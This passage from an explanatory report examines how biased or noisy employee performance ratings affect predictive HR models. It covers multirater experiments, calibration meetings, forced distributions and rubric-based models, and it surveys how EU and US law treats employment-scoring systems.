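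### Several raters

Ockenfels, Sliwka and Werner (2025), in *Multirater Performance Evaluations and Incentives*, tested whether several supervisors rate more accurately than one. Their experiment, described in more detail in the 2024 working paper, had 200 participants in Cologne. In each of ten rounds, an employee spent four minutes counting sevens in blocks of digits. Supervisors saw only the number of blocks counted correctly plus a random error with a standard deviation of three. They earned more the closer their rating was to the true number.

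Some employees had one supervisor with one such signal. Others had three supervisors, each with a different signal, who discussed the case in a chat for 150 seconds and were paid only if they agreed on a rating. A third group had one supervisor who saw three signals, which separates the value of more information from the value of discussion.

A supervisor who reasons correctly should move the rating by only part of any difference in the signal, because some of the difference is noise. With $M$ signals, that part is

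$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \sigma_e^2/M}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true performance and $\sigma_e$ that of the error. This is the reliability formula again. One signal had a reliability of .53 and three had .77, close to the .52 and .76 that Shen and colleagues calculated for one and three real supervisors.

| | One supervisor, one signal | One supervisor, three signals | Three supervisors, three signals |
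|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted response to the signal | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Actual response | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Average error, rounds 1–5 (blocks) | 2.12 | 1.73 | 1.94 |
| Average error, rounds 6–10 (blocks) | 2.37 | 1.52 | 1.75 |

Employees typically completed about eight blocks, so these errors are large. In the first five rounds, the differences in accuracy could have been due to chance. In the last five, when the rating determined the employee's pay, three supervisors were about a quarter more accurate than one. A single supervisor with three signals did at least as well as the three supervisors, so the gain came from the extra information, not from the conversation.

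Better ratings may also have improved employees' performance. In the final two rounds, employees with three supervisors completed about one more block than those with one, after adjusting for earlier performance. That estimate is marginally significant, and the difference over all five rounds with rating-based pay was smaller and could have been due to chance.

The experiment's conditions favoured groups. Supervisors were anonymous, had no favourites and all wanted an accurate answer, and they agreed in 269 of 270 cases. Their errors were also independent, whereas raters in an office hear the same gossip, so their errors can be correlated. If performance accounts for 65% of the variance in one rating, it accounts for 85% of the variance in the average of three when errors are independent, but only 74% when errors correlate at .5. Extra raters also take time, and a third rater who has never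 seen Ruth handle a claim adds little useful information.

### Calibration meetings and forced distributions

A calibration meeting is the usual way to combine several managers' knowledge. Ockenfels and colleagues cite a 2011 survey of large American companies in which 54% of respondents with a formal evaluation process had a calibration or group review.

Their review of studies from real firms found mixed results. Grabner and others found that calibration panels tend to discipline supervisors who supply biased information. Demeré and others found that ratings were less lenient but also more compressed in firms with calibration committees. Bol and others found that ratings moved closer to the distribution the firm wanted, and that supervisors behaved strategically in the process. These studies observed existing practice, so other differences between firms or supervisors could explain some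 of the results. In a laboratory study by Mengel, open discussion in committees introduced a gender bias into the evaluations.

Demeré's result could mean worse predictions from a model, because compression harms predictions more than uniform leniency does. A committee could make the ratings look more disciplined but leave the analyst with less information. The employer should keep the scores from before and after the meeting so that the analyst can test which set better predicts an outcome such as resignations or correctly settled claims.

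Forced distributions remove compression by rule, but they risk the sabotage and withheld help described earlier. They also create errors in small teams. Suppose a fifth of the insurer's staff are top performers, scattered at random among teams of nine. About 13% of teams will have none, and about 9% will have four or more. If every supervisor has to name two, the teams with none will get two undeserved top ratings, and those with four or more will lose at least two deserved ones. Applying the quota to a department of 200 would reduce this problem, but somebody would then have to compare people when no single supervisor knows them all.

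### Separate ratings, or none

Another option is to collect a second rating that has no effect on pay or promotion. Supervisors rate less generously when a rating is only for development. Ratings collected for research also had a higher interrater reliability than ratings from appraisal systems (.67 against .60), but this difference alone has little effect on prediction. If performance truly correlates −.20 with quitting, the observed correlation would change from about −.155 to −.164. Any larger benefit would have to come from a reduction in strategic distortion.

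That benefit may not last. Once an employer uses a model based on development ratings to decide who gets a retention raise, those ratings affect pay, and supervisors will learn this. Employees may also have spoken more openly in a development review because the employer told them it wouldn't count.

Dropping the rating avoids these problems but loses information about performance. It may also remove less of the distortion than expected. If last year's rating determined last year's raise, a model that includes the raise still contains the rating's errors. If the model is trained to predict the rating, removing ratings from its inputs does not remove the bias from the ratings it learns to predict.

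### Models built on expert-defined criteria

Isley and colleagues propose limiting a model to features that experts consider relevant to the decision. They worked with admissions officers at the master's programme described earlier, reading the evaluation guidelines, observing reviews and joining committee discussions. They then built a rubric of 396 measures, covering areas such as coursework, grades, work experience and the content of reference letters. Language models scored every application on each measure, and people reviewed discrepancies.

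The resulting model still learned from the biased scores, but it had little information about gender. A model could predict gender from the rubric features with an AUC of only 62%, compared with 99.6% from the full text. At every level of bias that Isley and colleagues tested, the rubric model admitted the class that was most gender-balanced and had the highest correct scores. Its classes were competitive on previous grades and entrance tests, but not always the best.

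They compared it with other ways of removing gender. Orthogonalisation removes anything correlated with gender from the features, which pushes the model towards admitting men and women at equal rates even if one group is better qualified. The class admitted using this method was weaker. Marginalisation averages the predictions for a male and a female version of each application. This guarantees that the two versions are treated equally, but here it penalised women. The original text model had slightly favoured them, apparently because gender was a proxy for relevant strengths that the text features did not capture, and averaging removed that advantage.

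The rubric took a lot of expert time and cannot correct every kind of bias. A model can still learn the wrong weight for a legitimate criterion, as it did for applicants' subjects in the earlier test.

The method is also harder to apply to performance ratings than to admissions. An application includes transcripts and letters from people who won't decide on admission, whereas much of the information about Ruth's work in her personnel file comes from the supervisor who also rated her. If he describes her work unfairly, a language model that scores his description against a rubric will reproduce his view across 396 columns. The insurer would do better with criteria that draw on claims records, customer correspondence and work samples. Nobody seems to have published a test of the method on employees.

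### What the law covers

The main rules differ in whether they apply to a model that only advises a manager and whether they require anyone to check the ratings.

| Rule | Applies to these models | Reaches a model that only advises | Requires a check of the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | From 2 December 2027 | Yes, if it scores individuals for decisions about their jobs | Partly, through checks on training data |
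| EU data protection law (GDPR), automated decisions | Since 2018 | Only if the decision depends heavily on the score | No |
| US federal discrimination law | Now | Yes | Not in advance |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Since July 2023, for promotions | Only if the score outweighs other factors | No, only of the model's results |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | AI provisions since January 2026 | Yes | No |
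| California civil rights regulations | Since October 2025 | Yes | No |
| California privacy regulations | From January 2027 | No, if a person genuinely decides | No |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. *Recital 57* of the Act's preamble, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, includes in this category systems used in decisions on promotion and termination and systems that monitor or evaluate workers. A model that scores employees for promotion or layoffs is therefore covered. A model that predicts who will quit is most likely covered too if it helps decide who gets a raise, because pay is one of the terms of employment. A forecast of how many people will leave next year probably isn't covered if it doesn't score individuals.

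These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and moved the date for employment systems to 2 December 2027 (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A system already in use by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly, and it is debatable whether retraining a model every year counts as such a change. Public authorities must make even unchanged systems comply by 2 August 2030.

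A model remains subject to the rules even if a manager makes the final decision, at least on the Commission's current reading. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, under the draft guidelines that the Commission published for consultation in May 2026, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. The Act exempts systems with a narrow or preparatory role, but Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that a system loses the exemption if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal aspects of them. The GDPR's definition of profiling specifically includes predicting someone's performance at work.

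The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples, describes a scheduling system that ranks workers by punctuality, the shifts they accept, and customers' and managers' ratings, then gives the best shifts to those at the top. The Commission treats this system as high-risk. It exempts a writing assistant that polishes promotion reports after managers have settled the ratings, a tool that collects attendance records without scoring anyone, and a system that uses anonymised data to look for bias in past hiring decisions. A similar audit of old performance ratings should be exempt for the same reason.

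The Act's rule on training data comes closest to requiring a check of ratings. The provider (the system's developer) has to examine the data for possible biases and take steps to correct them, and the data should be as free of errors as possible. An employer that builds its own model is the provider. One that buys a model has lighter duties, such as assigning competent people to oversee it, informing workers beforehand, and making sure that the input data it controls is relevant and representative, though ratings can meet that standard and still be unfair.

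Looking for bias may require sensitive data such as ethnicity, which the GDPR normally restricts. The 2026 amendment allows employers to use such data to find and correct bias in AI systems where this is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do. They have to protect it, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The amendment lets employers that only use a system run these checks, but doesn't require them to. Gender and age aren't in the restricted category, so comparing the ratings of women and men is legally simpler.

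### The GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then demand human review and contest the result. A dismissal qualifies as significant, and a denied promotion probably does.

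A decision can legally count as automated even if a manager signs it off. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform over alleged fraud, and found that the human review had been little more than symbolic. Later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another party draws strongly on it when deciding. By the same logic, a score predicting whether an employee will quit or be promoted could fall under Article 22 of the GDPR if managers nearly always follow it. The Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025, so employers should check the text in force.

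Other GDPR duties apply however much a manager contributes. Personal data must be accurate for its purpose, and employees can ask to see theirs and have errors corrected. In the *Nowak* case of 2017, the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's paper are the candidate's personal data, which suggests that a supervisor's rating is also the employee's personal data. Ruth could therefore insist on correcting a 3.4 that should have been recorded as a 4.4, but she would find it much harder to replace her supervisor's honest opinion with her own. The law also limits the reuse of data for new purposes, such as using a rating collected for development in a promotion model.

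### The United States

Federal law has no special rule for models that predict employees' careers. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and other statutes prohibit discrimination based on disability or, for people aged 40 and over, age. These laws apply to promotions, pay and dismissals whether the decision came from a manager, a model or both.

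An employee can claim intentional discrimination or disparate impact, which means that a neutral practice disadvantages a group without a sufficient business reason. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), supervisors had used their own judgement to deny a Black bank employee several promotions. The Supreme Court held that disparate impact claims can cover such subjective practices, so employees can use them to challenge ratings as well as tests.

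Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. At the insurer, a group shift of 0.3 standard deviations would fail that test even if the cutoff admitted half of the favoured group, because the ratio would be 0.76.

*Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) comes closest to requiring employers to check their ratings. The company defended its tests by showing that employees' scores correlated with supervisors' rankings of them. The Supreme Court was unconvinced, partly because the supervisors had applied a vague standard and nobody could tell what they had been judging. An employer that defends a model by showing that it predicts ratings could face the same objection. But an employer has to make that defense only after someone has shown a disparate impact, so no employer has to examine its ratings beforehand.

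An employer can also be liable for a supervisor's bias even when the person making the final decision is impartial. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), supervisors hostile to an employee's military service had built up a disciplinary record against him, and a human-resources executive relied on that record to dismiss him. The Supreme Court held that the hospital could be liable. The case concerned a law protecting members of the armed forces, but courts have applied its reasoning to other discrimination cases, and it would fit a prejudiced rating that influenced a decision through a model's prediction.

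The law also restricts how employers can correct ratings. Since 1991 Title VII has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment tests by race or sex when choosing people for jobs or promotions. A performance rating may or may not count as a test, but adding 0.12 points to the rating of everyone in one group would risk a lawsuit either way. Isley and colleagues warn that orthogonalisation might be illegal for a similar reason. Retraining raters or changing the criteria for everyone is safer.

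In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. Employees can still sue, so the order reduces the chance of a government investigation but not the employer's liability.

State and city rules add more specific duties. New York City requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated tools used for hiring or promotion. The auditor compares selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity, but doesn't check whether the underlying performance ratings were fair. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the only factor in the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides a human conclusion. They don't cover a model used only for retention offers or layoffs.

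Illinois law goes further by barring employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions on promotion, training, discipline or discharge, among others, and by requiring them to tell employees when they use AI for such decisions. California's civil rights regulations apply even to systems that only help a person decide, and require employers to keep the related records for four years. They don't require bias testing, but a court can consider whether the employer did any. The state's separate privacy regulations give workers rights to notice and information from January 2027, but cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI in 2024. In 2025 legislators postponed it to the end of June 2026 while they negotiated changes, so employers there need to check the current text.
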